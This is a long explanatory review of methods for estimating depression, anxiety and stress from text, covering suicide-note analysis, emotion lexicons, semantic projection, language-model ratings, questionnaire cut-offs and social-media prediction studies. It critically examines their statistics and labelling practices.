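Some of these substitutions are sensible, such as "horrible" for "bad". Others are badly wrong. The first writer mentions the heart because of an illness, but the network receives "love". "Job" becomes "good", although the writer had been afraid of losing it. "Worry" stays in, although the writer was saying they didn't want to cause any. "Patient" is probably among the 355 words because somebody had felt patient, meaning calm, but word2vec connects it to "doctor" through its medical sense.

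The parser kept 14 words from this note, of which only three were already among the 355. Six of the replacements for the other 11 had a similarity below 0.6. A stricter threshold of 0.6 would have removed "love" for "heart" and "good" for "job", but it would also have removed "sad" for "goodbye", one of the better matches, and kept "patient" for "doctor".

The model's estimates for the first note were 4 for depression, 10 for anxiety and 26 for stress, although the DASS-21 stress scale ends at 21. The stress estimate could exceed the maximum because the team chose an output function that turns negative values into zero and leaves positive values unchanged, so the estimates have no upper limit. The length of the text probably contributed too. The position weights and total distances were designed for lists of ten words, and this note had 14, including "love" three times, so the input was outside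 the range the network had learned from.

The second note consists of practical instructions, and the model gave it zero on all three scales. Those scores look right for a text without emotion, although the parser had given the network emotion words. It had replaced a polite "thank you" with "grateful", two mentions of houses with "family" both times, and an instruction not to sell something with "cheap" (by way of "buy"). The note also mentions a funeral, but the list of replacements has no entry for it, apparently because none of the 355 words was close enough. The output function turns every negative value into zero, so a text with no feeling in it and one full of pleasant words can get the same score.

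Two notes are too few to estimate how often the parser goes wrong. That would require checking the replacements in a larger sample of notes by hand. But the team drew the two notes at random, one from those with high estimates and one from those with low estimates, rather than picking the worst errors.

### Emotion expressed and emotion felt

Most of the 142 notes received low estimates. Fatima and colleagues suggest that the writers tried not to fill their last messages with negative emotion. Many expressed love and gratitude, and used euphemisms for their death. A reader finds such a note sad because of what happened afterwards, which the model has no access to.

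The team concedes that DASentimental can't capture how the writers felt before, during or after writing. They say it measures the emotions a text explicitly expresses, because they trained it on emotion words without context.

This aim is reasonable for comparing the tone of many letters, but it doesn't fit well with how the team trained the model. The network learned to predict DASS-21 scores, which reflect how people say they have felt. If its output measures only expressed emotion, DASS-21 points and severity bands lose their usual meaning. The replacement errors are a problem on either reading, because someone who writes about a heart complaint has not expressed love.

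The team compared the estimates with published ratings of the words in the notes. Having human readers rate how much depression, anxiety or stress each note expresses would have tested the claim directly.

### How words get their ratings

The ratings come from a lexicon that the computer scientist Saif Mohammad published in 2018. It gives the valence and arousal of about 20,000 English words, along with a third dimension, dominance, which is roughly how much control a word suggests. To produce it, Mohammad showed people four words at a time and asked them to pick the one with the most and the one with the least of a quality, such as pleasantness. This avoids a weakness of ordinary rating scales, on which one person's 6 may be another person's 8. The score of a word is

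(times chosen as most − times chosen as least) / times shown

Suppose people see "tired" 40 times and choose it as the most pleasant word twice and as the least pleasant 22 times. Its score is (2 − 22) / 40 = −0.5, which becomes 0.25 when rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A 2025 version extended the lexicon to more than 55,000 terms, including common phrases.

Such ratings are useful averages of how people react to a word on its own, but they don't distinguish between its senses, so "heart" gets the same rating in a love letter and in a medical history. Phrases in the newer version solve this problem only for fixed expressions. No word list can detect irony. In "Great, another night without sleep", the only clearly emotional word, "great", is pleasant. Dialect also matters, since some speakers use "sick" as a compliment.

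Culture and time add further errors. Fatima and colleagues note that people learn from those around them which emotions to express and how, so the same word may signal more distress in one group than in another. They also propose using DASentimental to follow the expression of distress through history. The model would then apply today's word associations to older texts, even where words such as "gay" have changed their meaning. Deng and Li (2026), in *Measuring Psychological Constructs from Social Media Text*, note that a trend in such scores can be interpreted only if the words kept their meanings while people's expression changed.

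Deng and Li also note that fixed word lists often match few words in short texts. In *Predicting Depression From Language-Based Emotion Dynamics*, only 29% of 538 Facebook updates contained a negative emotion word, compared with 56% of 1,318 tweets, although the tweets were shorter on average (15 words against 19). A count of negative words would therefore be zero for most of the Facebook updates, and would make the Twitter users look more distressed whether or not they were.

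### Emotion words and people's own reports

*Emotional States vs. Emotional Words in Social Media (2015)* tested whether emotion words reveal feelings by comparing the emotion words in people's posts with their answers to a questionnaire on positive and negative emotion. Among 515 Facebook users and 448 Twitter users, the correlations were only 0.1 to 0.2, so the words accounted for 1% to 4% of the differences between people in reported emotion. With rare exceptions, the correlations stayed low for different periods around the questionnaire, and even for participants who said they often express emotions on social media.

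Spoken language did no better than posts in one study, so people's choice of what to post may not explain the weak link. Warren (2019) described the study for the British Psychological Society in *People who use more happy words are not necessarily happier*. The researchers recorded clips of people's everyday speech and counted the emotion words with Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), the most widely used program of this kind. They compared each questionnaire that a participant filled in about their current mood with the average counts over the surrounding three hours. Across 1,579 such comparisons, neither positive nor negative words were associated with mood.

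Kross, Verduyn and colleagues (2019), in *Does Counting Emotion Words on Online Social Networks Provide a Window Into...*, also challenge the assumption that emotion words in posts reflect how the writer feels. They compared word counts with the judgments of human raters who read the same Facebook posts. This comparison can separate two reasons word counts might fail. If the raters' judgments matched how people felt and the word counts did not, the posts would contain the information and the counting method would be missing it. If neither matched, people would not be showing their feelings in their posts.

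Other studies did find a link. In *Sharing feelings online*, Settanni and Marengo (2015) gave depression, anxiety and stress questionnaires to 201 adult Facebook users in northern Italy. People with more depression and anxiety expressed negative emotions more often in their posts, while people under more stress used fewer positive emoticons. *Emotion Vocabulary Reflects State of Well-Being*, from Neuroscience News, describes a study in which Vera Vine's team looked at the variety of emotion words rather than their number. Among 1,567 students who wrote essays, those who used a wider range of negative emotion words reported more depression.

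These results could both be true, because the speech study followed changes in mood over hours, whereas Settanni and Marengo compared people who differed in their general level of distress. A person's typical vocabulary may contain a little information about their typical state even if it hardly changes as their mood shifts during the day. That would fit Tølbøll's meta-analysis, which found a correlation of 0.12 between negative words and depression severity. A lexicon might then help a little in comparing large groups of people, but it would be a poor way to detect that one person's mood is getting worse.

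### Placing a text on a line from happy to sad

Newer methods try to use the meaning of whole phrases and sentences. One of them, semantic projection, needs no training on questionnaire scores. Luongo, Marocco and Milano (2026), in *Measuring Psychological States Through Semantic Projection*, average the embeddings of some words for good states, such as "happy", and subtract the average for bad states, such as "sad". The result, a, is a direction that runs from sad to happy. A text with embedding x gets the score

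score = (x · a) / |a|

In the same invented example, let "happy" be (−0.7, 0.2). Subtracting "sad", (0.9, 0.2), from "happy" gives a = (−1.6, 0). "Tired" then scores −0.7 and "helps" scores 0.4, so "tired" is on the sad side and "helps" is on the happy side. Luongo and colleagues also built directions from full questionnaire items, such as "I felt depressed", instead of single words.

They tested the method on 145 people, most of them British, who answered direct questions about whether they had been depressed or worried in the past two weeks. Depending on the format, people picked words from a list, or wrote words, phrases or a paragraph. Many of them did this again two weeks later, which gave 247 sets of answers. The table gives correlations with the PHQ-9 for depression and the GAD-7 for anxiety:

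| Answer format | PHQ-9, direction from words | PHQ-9, direction from items | GAD-7, direction from words | GAD-7, direction from items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words picked from a list | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Own words | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Phrases | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Free text, scored as a whole | 0.12 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| Free text, average over sentences | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.67 |

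(The items come from the CES-D, a depression questionnaire, and from an anxiety scale by Zung.)

Luongo and colleagues corrected these figures for measurement error in the questionnaires, so the raw correlations were lower. For depression and people's own words, they were 0.61 to 0.66.

Free text gave the worst results when a single embedding represented a whole paragraph, which might describe a bad week, a helpful friend and plans for the summer. When paragraphs were scored using the direction from words, the agreement between two halves of the same paragraph gave a reliability of 0.21 for depression, compared with 0.89 for words picked from a list. Scoring each sentence separately and averaging the results helped a lot.

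Luongo and colleagues also ran VADER, a sentiment lexicon with extra rules for negation, intensifiers and punctuation. It did about as well as semantic projection on words and phrases, but on free text, projection's correlations with the questionnaires were 0.22 to 0.28 higher. This comparison favors projection, because for each questionnaire the team used the best of three directions and the best of three ways to score a text, chosen on the same data, while they ran VADER only once, on the whole text. When projection was also applied to the whole text, without splitting it into sentences, its best correlation was 0.59 with both the CES-D and the PHQ-9. VADER's correlations, inferred from the reported figures, were about 0.57 and 0.48. Much of projection's advantage for depression therefore seems to come from splitting the text into sentences and choosing the best result, which might also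 have improved VADER's correlations.

The lexicon probably did well on short answers, despite the near-zero correlations in everyday speech, because these participants were answering a question about their depression. A reply such as "hopeless, tired, empty" leaves little room for irony or a change of topic. Neither method has to find signs of depression in a text about something else, as a program that reads emails or suicide notes must.

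### Language models as readers of stories

Another approach is to have a language model judge how a person tells a story. Ma, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Level Narrative Evaluation Outperforms Lexical Features for Mental Health*, collected 830 Chinese texts in which people aged 9 to 50 had written about emotionally significant experiences. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that is now old, rate each text on whether the story has a setting and a resolution, how well its parts connect, how biased the writer's reasoning seems and how much distress the writer reports. A second model then predicted questionnaire scores from these ratings. The team compared this with LIWC word counts and with embeddings that measured how closely each sentence relates to the next. The table shows the explained variance, R²:

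| Inputs | Depression | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| Age and gender only | 0.311 | 0.130 |
| Word counts | 0.207 | 0.140 |
| Similarity between sentences | −0.014 | −0.034 |
| GPT-4o's ratings | 0.295 | 0.204 |
| Everything except GPT-4o's ratings | 0.294 | 0.192 |
| Everything | 0.332 | 0.235 |

The ratings clearly did better than word counts. But age and gender alone predicted depression slightly better than the ratings did. Adding all the text measures to age and gender raised R² for depression by only 0.02, well within the variation between test folds. For anxiety, the gain was about 0.10.

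Age probably predicts depression so well here because the texts came from six projects, ranging from a program for primary school pupils to treatments for traumatized adults. A writer's age is therefore a good indication of which project they belonged to, and so of how distressed they were likely to be. The text measures may have benefited in the same way, since a ten-year-old's story is easy to recognize as a child's. The researchers could check for this by testing the ratings within a single project.

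Ma and colleagues tested the ratings of structure and of psychological content only in combination, so their results don't establish their conclusion that a story's organization carries more information about mental health than its vocabulary. The rating for biased thinking was the most influential, and the one for reported distress came third for both conditions. Both ratings depend on what people write as well as on how they arrange it.

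### Models trained on invented people

Stella, who worked on DASentimental, also took part in De Duro and colleagues' project, which trained models on text from invented people. No large dataset in which real people explain each of their questionnaire answers seems to exist, so the team had nine language models generate answers and explanations for invented people. For the PHQ-9, each language model played 2,500 characters, and the researchers assigned some of them high levels of depression, anxiety or stress.

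Part of the input again comes from a lexicon, which links words to eight emotions. The program checks whether each emotion is more common in a text than in random sets of words of the same size. The rest of the input comes from a network of the text's words, linked by grammar and synonymy. In texts by the more depressed characters, a few central ideas tended to have many loosely attached details. De Duro and colleagues interpret this as a possible sign of rumination, the habit of going over the same negative thoughts. The pattern for anxiety was the opposite, with ideas spread more evenly. However, longer texts also produce larger networks, and the team says that anyone interpreting the pattern clinically must first control for text length.

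De Duro and colleagues also tested the models on other kinds of text, starting with diary entries that one of the language models wrote for characters with very low or very high scores. Their results for the PHQ-9 convert to an AUC of 0.95, which means the estimates separated the two groups almost perfectly. On transcribed speech from real depressed patients and a comparison group, all Italian speakers, the AUC was 0.70 and the accuracy 62%. A second model, trained on the depression scale of the DASS-21, did better, with an AUC of 0.78 and an accuracy of 68%. It correctly identified 73% of the patients and 62% of the comparison group.

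The team did not test the anxiety and stress estimates on real people, because the recordings had no labels for either. Even on the artificial diaries, both were harder to estimate than depression. When the language model wrote diaries for characters with very low or very high anxiety, the AUC of the anxiety estimates was only 0.62. The AUC was 0.72 for stress and 0.88 for depression.

The ranking of real people was better than chance, but the scores were very inaccurate. The PHQ-9 model gave the typical patient a score of 6.4 and the typical member of the comparison group 5.1. With the usual cut-off of 10, it would have missed more than half of the patients. The team reached 62% accuracy only by setting a new cut-off using the clinical labels of the other participants.

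The DASS-21 model erred in the other direction. Its typical scores were 32 for patients and 21 for the comparison group, although the paper gives the scale as 0 to 20. The model is a random forest, so its estimates are averages of training scores and can't exceed the highest one. The training scores must therefore have been on a different scale, perhaps the doubled one that runs to 42. In that case, the model would place the typical person without a depression diagnosis on the border between moderate and severe depression.

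## Dividing scores into high and low

DASentimental gave most of the 142 suicide notes low estimates, and there were no questionnaire scores to check them against. Fatima and colleagues therefore sorted the notes into "high" and "low" groups for each state and compared the words in the two groups. The median, the usual cut-off, normally puts half of the cases on each side, but here it gave very unequal groups because most of the notes had estimates of zero. The team instead placed the cut-offs where histograms of the estimates seemed to change shape abruptly, at 6 for depression, 2 for anxiety and 4 for stress.

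These cut-offs have no particular connection to distress. On the usual DASS-21 bands, anxiety scores up to 3 and stress scores up to 7 are normal, so a note could count as high on both scales even if both its estimates were in the normal range. A different collection of letters would also have produced different histograms and therefore different cut-offs.

The preprint presents the note about the heart complaint as an example of high depression, anxiety and stress. But the note's depression estimate was 4.04, and the team's rule puts depression estimates below 6 in the low group. Either the label is a mistake or the team sorted the notes by a different rule from the one they describe.

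### Testing the high and low groups

The comparison relied on the circumplex model, which arranges emotions by valence and arousal. It treats depression as unpleasant with low arousal, anxiety as unpleasant with high arousal, and stress as between the two. The team looked up the notes' words in Mohammad's lexicon of valence and arousal ratings. Words in the high-depression notes had a lower median valence than words in the low-depression notes, and words in the high-anxiety notes had a higher median arousal than words in the low-anxiety notes. There was no difference for stress.

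The anxiety result contains an error. The team used the Kruskal-Wallis test, which ranks all the values together and measures how far apart the groups' average ranks are. For two groups, the p-value comes from a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. The depression statistic of 6.889 gives p = 0.009, which matches the preprint. The anxiety statistic of 3.2014 gives p = 0.074, but the preprint reports 0.007, which would require a statistic of about 7.3. The p-value most likely has an extra zero. Fatima and colleagues repeat the same anxiety statistic and p-value in the published version and list anxiety among the confirmed predictions in its abstract. At the team's threshold of 0.05, the difference for anxiety is not significant.

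The depression result is also weaker than it looks. It is one of six comparisons (three states, each with two ratings), and the more comparisons a team makes, the more likely it is that at least one will be significant by chance. The simplest correction divides the significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.0083. The p-value for depression, 0.0087 before rounding, is slightly above that.

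A bigger problem is that the team compared all the words in one group of notes with all the words in the other. The unit of analysis was therefore the word, although the model had scored whole notes. Words from the same note are not independent, because someone who writes "pain" is more likely to write "suffering" as well. Suppose each note has 50 rated words, and 5% of the variation in valence is between notes rather than within them (both values are invented). The test then overstates its statistic by a factor of

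1 + (50 − 1) × 0.05 = 3.45.

Dividing 6.889 by 3.45 gives 2.0, which corresponds to p = 0.16. Pooling the words also gives long notes more influence than short ones. The team could have avoided both problems by calculating each note's average valence and comparing the 142 averages.

Even a clear difference would have been weak evidence that the estimates are valid, because the model and the lexicon depend on the same words. Fatima and colleagues report that notes with high depression estimates mentioned "pain" and "boredom" more often. Such words raise the model's estimate and also lower the average valence, because people rate them as unpleasant. The two methods would therefore agree about a note even if both were wrong about its writer, and a simple count of unpleasant words would probably have passed the same test.

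The check was still worth doing because the lexicon rated the writers' own words, while the network received the parser's replacements. A parser that had completely scrambled the notes would therefore probably have failed. But passing shows only that the replacements kept some of the unpleasantness of the original words.

### What a split costs

Splitting the notes also discarded information. After the split, a note with an estimate of 6.1 is in the same group as one with an estimate of 20, and in the opposite group from one with an estimate of 5.9.

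For a normally distributed score, it is possible to calculate how much a split at the median costs. Replace each person's score with +1 if it is above the median and −1 if it is below. The correlation between this label and the original score equals the average distance from the mean in standard deviations, which is

√(2/π) = 0.80.

If the score is linearly related to some other measure, the high/low label's correlation with that measure is 0.80 times the score's, and the label explains only 64% (0.80²) as much of the variance. DASentimental's correlation of 0.70 with depression scores would fall to 0.56, and its R² from 0.49 to 0.31. When the relationship is weak, using the label reduces the chance of detecting it about as much as discarding the data from 73 of 200 people.

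Unequal groups usually cost more. If the label marks only the top 10% of people, the factor is 0.58 instead of 0.80.

Splitting both the estimates and the true scores into high and low shows how errors affect individuals. With a correlation of 0.70 and both splits at the median, 75% of people would get the right label, compared with 50% by guessing. Many of the other 25% would have scores close to the median, so labeling them "high" or "low" would make a small error look much larger.

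The factor of 0.80 doesn't apply to the suicide notes, because their estimates cluster at zero. But the team didn't need to split the estimates. They could have correlated each note's estimate with the average valence of its words, using ranks to handle the uneven distribution. They did correlate the three unsplit estimates with each other, and found ordinary (Pearson) correlations of 0.35 for depression and anxiety, 0.50 for depression and stress, and 0.59 for anxiety and stress.

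### Moving the PHQ-9 cut-off by one point

The PHQ-9 cut-off of 10 is much better supported by evidence than the cut-offs for the notes. *Accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for screening to detect major depression* (Negeri, Levis and colleagues, 2021) combined the individual data of 44,503 people from 100 studies. Everyone had completed the PHQ-9 and a diagnostic interview within two weeks of each other, and 10% had major depression.

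The PHQ-9's measured accuracy depended on the type of interview it was compared with. A cut-off of 10 had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 85% against semistructured interviews, in which trained clinicians can rephrase questions and use their judgment. Sensitivity was only 64%, although specificity was 88%, against fully structured interviews, which have a fixed script that people without clinical training can read out. Sensitivity was 74% and specificity was 89% against the MINI, a brief structured interview. Negeri and colleagues think that the scripted interviews lead to a diagnosis of depression in many people who don't have it. These people tend to have low PHQ-9 scores, so they look like cases that the questionnaire missed.

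Even a model that predicted perfectly who scores 10 or more on the PHQ-9 would miss 15% of the people whom a clinician would diagnose with depression, and would wrongly flag 15% of the rest.

The next table applies the figures for semistructured interviews to 1,000 people, 100 of whom are depressed:

| Cut-off | Depressed, flagged | Depressed, missed | Not depressed, flagged | Total flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
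| 7 | 95 | 5 | 288 | 383 |
| 8 | 92 | 8 | 234 | 326 |
| 9 | 89 | 11 | 180 | 269 |
| 10 | 85 | 15 | 135 | 220 |
| 11 | 81 | 19 | 108 | 189 |
| 12 | 75 | 25 | 90 | 165 |
| 13 | 67 | 33 | 63 | 130 |

Lowering the PHQ-9 cut-off from 10 to 9 changes the label of 49 people, 4 of them depressed and 45 not. One point is the difference between sleeping badly on "several days" and on "more than half the days". Text-based estimates are typically off by several points.

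The best cut-off also varied slightly between groups. The sum of sensitivity and specificity was highest at 11 for women and 9 for men, and at 11 for people under 60 and 10 for older people. But these cut-offs raised the sum by at most 2 percentage points compared with 10, and Negeri and colleagues advise against using different cut-offs for different groups.

### Cut-offs chosen from the data

Researchers often try every possible cut-off on their participants and choose the best one, usually the one with the highest Youden index (sensitivity + specificity − 1). They then report its accuracy on the same participants, which is the same mistake as choosing a model using its test data.

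Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, measured the consequences. They treated the same 44,503 people as a whole population, in which the best cut-off was 8. (It was not 10 because they combined all types of interview.) They then drew 1,000 random samples of each of four sizes and chose the best cut-off in each sample:

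| People per sample | Samples that found the right cut-off | Range of chosen cut-offs | Average overestimate of sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17% | 2 to 21 | 6.4 points |
| 200 | | | 4.9 points |
| 500 | | | 2.2 points |
| 1,000 | 33% | 5 to 11 | 1.8 points |

(The blanks are values that the text of the study does not give.)

Specificity stayed within 1 percentage point of the true value. It probably differed from sensitivity because a sample of 100 contains only about 10 depressed people, so each of them changes the sensitivity by about 10 points. The cut-off with the best result often happens to be just below the score of one or two of these people. A few lucky scores have little effect on specificity because it is calculated from the other 90 or so people.

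When Levis and colleagues used a cut-off of 8 in every sample instead of choosing a new one, the average overestimate disappeared. Results from small samples were still imprecise, but they were as likely to be too low as too high.

The same problem occurs with a questionnaire for depression around childbirth, not just with the PHQ-9. *Data-driven methods distort optimal cutoffs and accuracy estimates of depression screening tools* (2021) describes the same experiment on that questionnaire with 13,255 people. Only 30% of samples of 100 people gave the right cut-off, and sensitivity was 6.5 percentage points too high on average. With samples of 1,000 people, 71% gave the right cut-off.

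Samples of 100 or 200 people are normal in this field. A review that Levis and colleagues cite covered 172 studies of depression questionnaires, with a median of 194 participants and about 20 cases of depression. In 76% of the studies, the best cut-off differed from the standard one, and 40% of those studies recommended their own cut-off for people like their participants. Many of these recommendations probably reflect chance rather than real differences between groups.

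The text studies in earlier sections are exposed to this problem in different ways. De Duro and colleagues chose a new cut-off for each participant using only the other participants' labels, which removes most of the bias. But they had only 115 people, so another sample could easily give a different cut-off. The cut-offs for the suicide notes can't have inflated a sensitivity, because nobody knew which writers were depressed. However, the team chose them after seeing the estimates, so it was free to pick any of several plausible values. Repeating the comparison with cut-offs of, say, 4, 5, 7 and 8 would have helped.

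### Counting the people above a cut-off

Some researchers estimate how common depression is by reporting the share of people who score at or above a cut-off. Levis, Benedetti and colleagues (2020), in *Patient Health Questionnaire-9 scores do not accurately estimate depression prevalence*, compared this share with the results of semistructured interviews in 44 studies with 9,242 participants. On average, 24.6% of people scored 10 or more, but only 12.1% had major depression.

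In the table for 1,000 people, a cut-off of 10 flags 220 people when only 100 are depressed, because the 135 false alarms outnumber the 15 missed cases. The exaggeration grows as depression becomes rarer. Where fewer than 10% of participants had depression, the questionnaire's figure was on average 3.8 times the interviews' figure, compared with 1.3 times where at least 20% had it.

This is not a defect of the PHQ-9 as a screening tool, because screening is supposed to "cast a wide net" so that a clinician can then examine the people who screen positive. Levis and colleagues compare reporting the share who screen positive as the prevalence of depression to counting every suspicious mammogram as breast cancer. They add that no cut-off marks a real boundary between people who are impaired and people who are not.

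With a higher cut-off of 14, estimates came within half a percentage point of the interviews on average, but in individual studies they ranged from 19 points too low to 30 points too high. None of the factors the researchers tested, including age, sex, country and type of clinic, explained these differences, so there is no obvious way to correct for them.

With text-based estimates, the share above a cut-off can also be too low. Models trained to minimize error tend to give estimates that are closer to the average than the true scores are. Suppose PHQ-9 scores are roughly normal with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 5, and a model's estimates correlate with them at 0.6. The estimates of a well-fitted linear model would have a standard deviation of 0.6 × 5 = 3. About 21% of the true scores would be above 10, but only about 9% of the estimates would be. This may partly explain why De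 Duro and colleagues' PHQ-9 model would have missed more than half of the patients at the usual cut-off. A cut-off that works for a questionnaire therefore can't simply be reused for a model that estimates the questionnaire's score.

### Choosing a cut-off from the costs of errors

Cut-offs are still useful for some decisions. A university counselling service that receives estimates for 1,000 students has to decide whether to contact each one. A fixed rule also has advantages over deciding case by case, because it treats people with the same score alike and outsiders can check it. It is sensible to keep the full scores for research and introduce a cut-off only when somebody has to act.

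Negeri and colleagues point out that there is no clinical reason to use the cut-off with the highest combined sensitivity and specificity (the highest Youden index). This rule weights missed cases against false alarms according to how many people in the sample are depressed. In a sample of 100 depressed people and 900 others, each missed case lowers sensitivity by 1/100 and each false alarm lowers specificity by 1/900, so the rule gives one missed case the same weight as nine false alarms. If only 10 of the 1,000 people were depressed, it would give one missed case the same weight as 99 false alarms, although the consequences of each error for the people involved would not have changed.

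It is better to choose the weights openly. Suppose the counselling service decides that missing a depressed student is as bad as contacting five students needlessly. The total cost of a cut-off is then

5 × missed cases + false alarms.

If a missed case is as bad as 5 false alarms, the numbers in the table give a total harm of 5 × 15 + 135 = 210 for a cut-off of 10 and 5 × 19 + 108 = 203 for a cut-off of 11, which is the lowest total. If a missed case is as bad as 10 false alarms, the best cut-off is 10, and if it is as bad as 20, the best is 7. If the service has only enough staff to contact 150 of the 1,000 students, it needs a cut-off of 13, whatever weight it gives to missed cases.

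For a model that gives probabilities, there is a simple formula. The service should contact anyone whose probability of depression is above

cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed case).

If a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold should be a predicted probability of 1/(1 + 9) = 10%. This threshold is right only if the model is well calibrated.

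How much weight to give false alarms and missed cases depends on what happens to the people who are flagged. An email with the counselling service's address barely inconveniences a student who is fine, but a visit from the police can do real harm. The same model may need a lower cut-off for sending emails than for sending the police. The service using the model should settle the weights and the cut-off before it sees the test results, then test that cut-off on new people and also report the results for nearby cut-offs.

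It is hardest to know how much a contact helps. Lowering the cut-off adds mostly people with mild symptoms, who may benefit less from treatment, and each extra assessment takes a clinician's time. In 2021, Negeri and colleagues knew of only one randomized trial of screening that had used the PHQ-9 or PHQ-8. It tested a cut-off of 10 on patients with recent heart disease and found no benefit. But only 7% of the patients scored 10 or higher, which left fewer than 40 in each screened group, too few to tell whether the cut-off was good.

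## Predicting questionnaire scores from a thousand people's tweets

The highest correlations so far came from people's answers to direct questions about their feelings. Tweets are a harder test because most are about something else. They are also a more relevant test, because much of the appeal of text-based estimates is that they might find people whom nobody has asked how they feel.

In *Machine learning of language use on Twitter reveals weak and non-specific predictions* (2022), Kelley, Ní Mhaonaigh and colleagues studied 1,006 adults, most of whom they recruited through a website for small paid jobs. The participants shared their Twitter accounts and filled in nine questionnaires, on depression, generalized anxiety, social anxiety, obsessive-compulsive symptoms, eating disorders, apathy, impulsivity, alcohol abuse and schizotypy (unusual beliefs and perceptions that resemble mild psychosis).

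The team took each person's posts from the previous 12 months and used LIWC to count words in about 90 categories, such as negative emotions and pronouns. They then trained an elastic net, a linear regression with one penalty that keeps the weights small and another that sets many of them to zero. They chose this method before seeing its results. They tuned it by nested cross-validation on 70% of the participants and tested it on the other 30%, about 300 people.

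### A very weak signal

The estimates correlated at 0.16 with depression scores, explaining 2.5% of the variance. With 300 people, the 95% interval for the correlation is about 0.05 to 0.27. The estimates are probably related to the scores, but too weakly to be of much use for judging individuals. The model's typical error was just over 1% smaller than the error from giving everyone the average score. If both the estimates and the true scores were split into high and low at the median, about 55% of people would get the right label, compared with 50% by guessing.

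Other people wrote much of the text, because the team included retweets and tweets that participants had liked. A model that used only participants' own tweets explained 1.0% of the variance, while one that used only their likes explained 2.6%. Kelley and colleagues suggest that likes explained more because there were over three times as many of them.

Age and gender predicted depression better than the text did. A model with text, age and gender had an R² of 0.045. When the team shuffled the text features between people but kept age and gender in place, R² fell only to 0.039, so the real text added 0.006. Some of the original 2.5% may also have come indirectly from age and gender, because younger people and women had higher depression scores and writing gives some indication of a person's age and gender.

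### Estimates that fit anxiety as well as depression

The team then compared the same depression estimates with the other questionnaires:

| Questionnaire | Correlation with the depression estimates | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Generalized anxiety | 0.21 | 0.041 |
| Schizotypy | 0.19 | 0.035 |
| Depression | 0.16 | 0.025 |
| Social anxiety | 0.16 | 0.025 |
| Eating disorders | 0.12 | 0.011 |
| Obsessive-compulsive symptoms | 0.12 | 0.011 |
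| Apathy | 0.11 | 0.008 |
| Alcohol abuse | 0.04 | −0.012 |

(For impulsivity, R² was also negative.)

A model trained on depression should fit depression best. This one did slightly better on generalized anxiety and schizotypy, so it lacked discriminant validity.

Some overlap is unavoidable because people who are depressed also tend to be anxious, but this doesn't fully explain the result. Assuming that depression and anxiety scores correlate at 0.7, estimates from a model that detected only depression would correlate with anxiety at 0.16 × 0.7 = 0.11. The actual correlation was 0.21. Under the same assumption, the estimates would correlate with depression at only about 0.02 among people who were equally anxious. The model seems to have detected something that several conditions share, probably general distress.

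The difference between 0.16 and 0.21 could easily be due to chance, so it is not good evidence that tweets reveal anxiety better than depression. A separate model trained for anxiety explained 4.5% of the variance in anxiety, only slightly more than the 4.1% explained by the depression model. For schizotypy, the figures were 3.7% and 3.5%.

The individual word categories were no more specific. The elastic net used "I", "me" and similar pronouns in 66% of its runs for depression, 96% for schizotypy and 100% for generalized anxiety. This fits the earlier finding by Tackman's team that such pronouns indicate a general proneness to distress. A service that contacted people based on these estimates would not know whether to offer help with depression, anxiety or something else.

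### The same people, labeled by keyword

Kelley and colleagues next replaced the questionnaire with a proxy label. They counted a participant as depressed if at least one post contained a word beginning with "depress", which was true of 44% of participants. They deleted all posts from the days when such a word appeared, then trained a model to predict the label from the remaining text.

The AUC was 0.83 and the accuracy 84%. With the same people and the same type of model, the AUC was only about 0.56 when "depressed" was defined instead as scoring above the cut-off on the depression questionnaire.

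The high AUC is misleading because each person's tweets supplied both the label and the evidence used to predict it. Someone who mentions depression on Monday may well tweet about therapy or mental health on Thursday. If Monday's tweets are deleted, Thursday's remain, so the model can learn to recognize people who discuss mental health.

The label may also partly reflect how much people tweet. A matching word appeared on about 2% of the days with tweets. If the chance were the same on every such day, someone who tweeted on 10 days would have an 18% chance of getting the label, compared with 98% for someone who tweeted on 200 days. LIWC's output includes the number of words, so the model could also have used how much people wrote to predict the label.

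Only half of the people with the keyword label scored above the questionnaire's cut-off. The reported accuracy figures imply that about 45% of all participants did. From these numbers, it is possible to reconstruct roughly what a group of 100 participants would look like:

| | Above the questionnaire cut-off | Below it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used a "depress" word | 22 | 22 | 44 |
| Never used one | 23 | 33 | 56 |
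| Total | 45 | 55 | 100 |

As a test for depression, the keyword would have a sensitivity of 49% and a specificity of 60%, little better than chance. It misses depressed people who never mention depression and includes anyone who calls the weather depressing. An AUC of 0.83 for predicting this label is therefore almost no evidence of how well the model detects depression.

### How common proxy labels are

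Chancellor and De Choudhury (2020), in *Methods in predictive techniques for mental health status on social media*, reviewed 75 studies from 2013 to 2018. Only 14 gave participants a screening questionnaire, and one used diagnostic codes from medical records. The most common method, in 27 studies, was to have people judge the posts or their writers. Another 25 relied on signs of affiliation, such as joining a forum or following an account, 17 on people's statements about their own condition, and 10 on keywords. (Some studies combined several methods.)

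The comparison groups were often just as uncertain. In 23 studies they consisted of random users, some of whom must have had the condition too. None of the anxiety studies specified whether "anxiety" meant a disorder, a symptom or a passing emotion. Only 32 of the 75 papers reported all five facts that the reviewers considered essential for reproducing a model, such as the number of inputs.

Newer studies have the same problem. Phiri, Makowa and colleagues (2025), in *Text-Based Depression Prediction on Social Media Using Machine Learning*, pooled 36 studies and found a correlation of 0.63, far above Kelley and colleagues' 0.16. But 20 of the 36 studies took their labels from statements such as "I was diagnosed with depression" or gave no information about their labels. The meta-analysis also used the best model from each study, so the labels are not the only cause of the gap. Fisher and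 colleagues excluded studies based only on social media from their own meta-analysis, partly because of circular labels.

For its general dataset, *A Benchmark Suite of Reddit-Derived Datasets for Mental Health Detection* (2026) compares posts from forums on depression, anxiety and other conditions with posts from forums on subjects such as politics, sports and bicycle touring. This can make the task easy, because a model can tell the two groups apart by topic without learning anything about how depressed people write about ordinary life.

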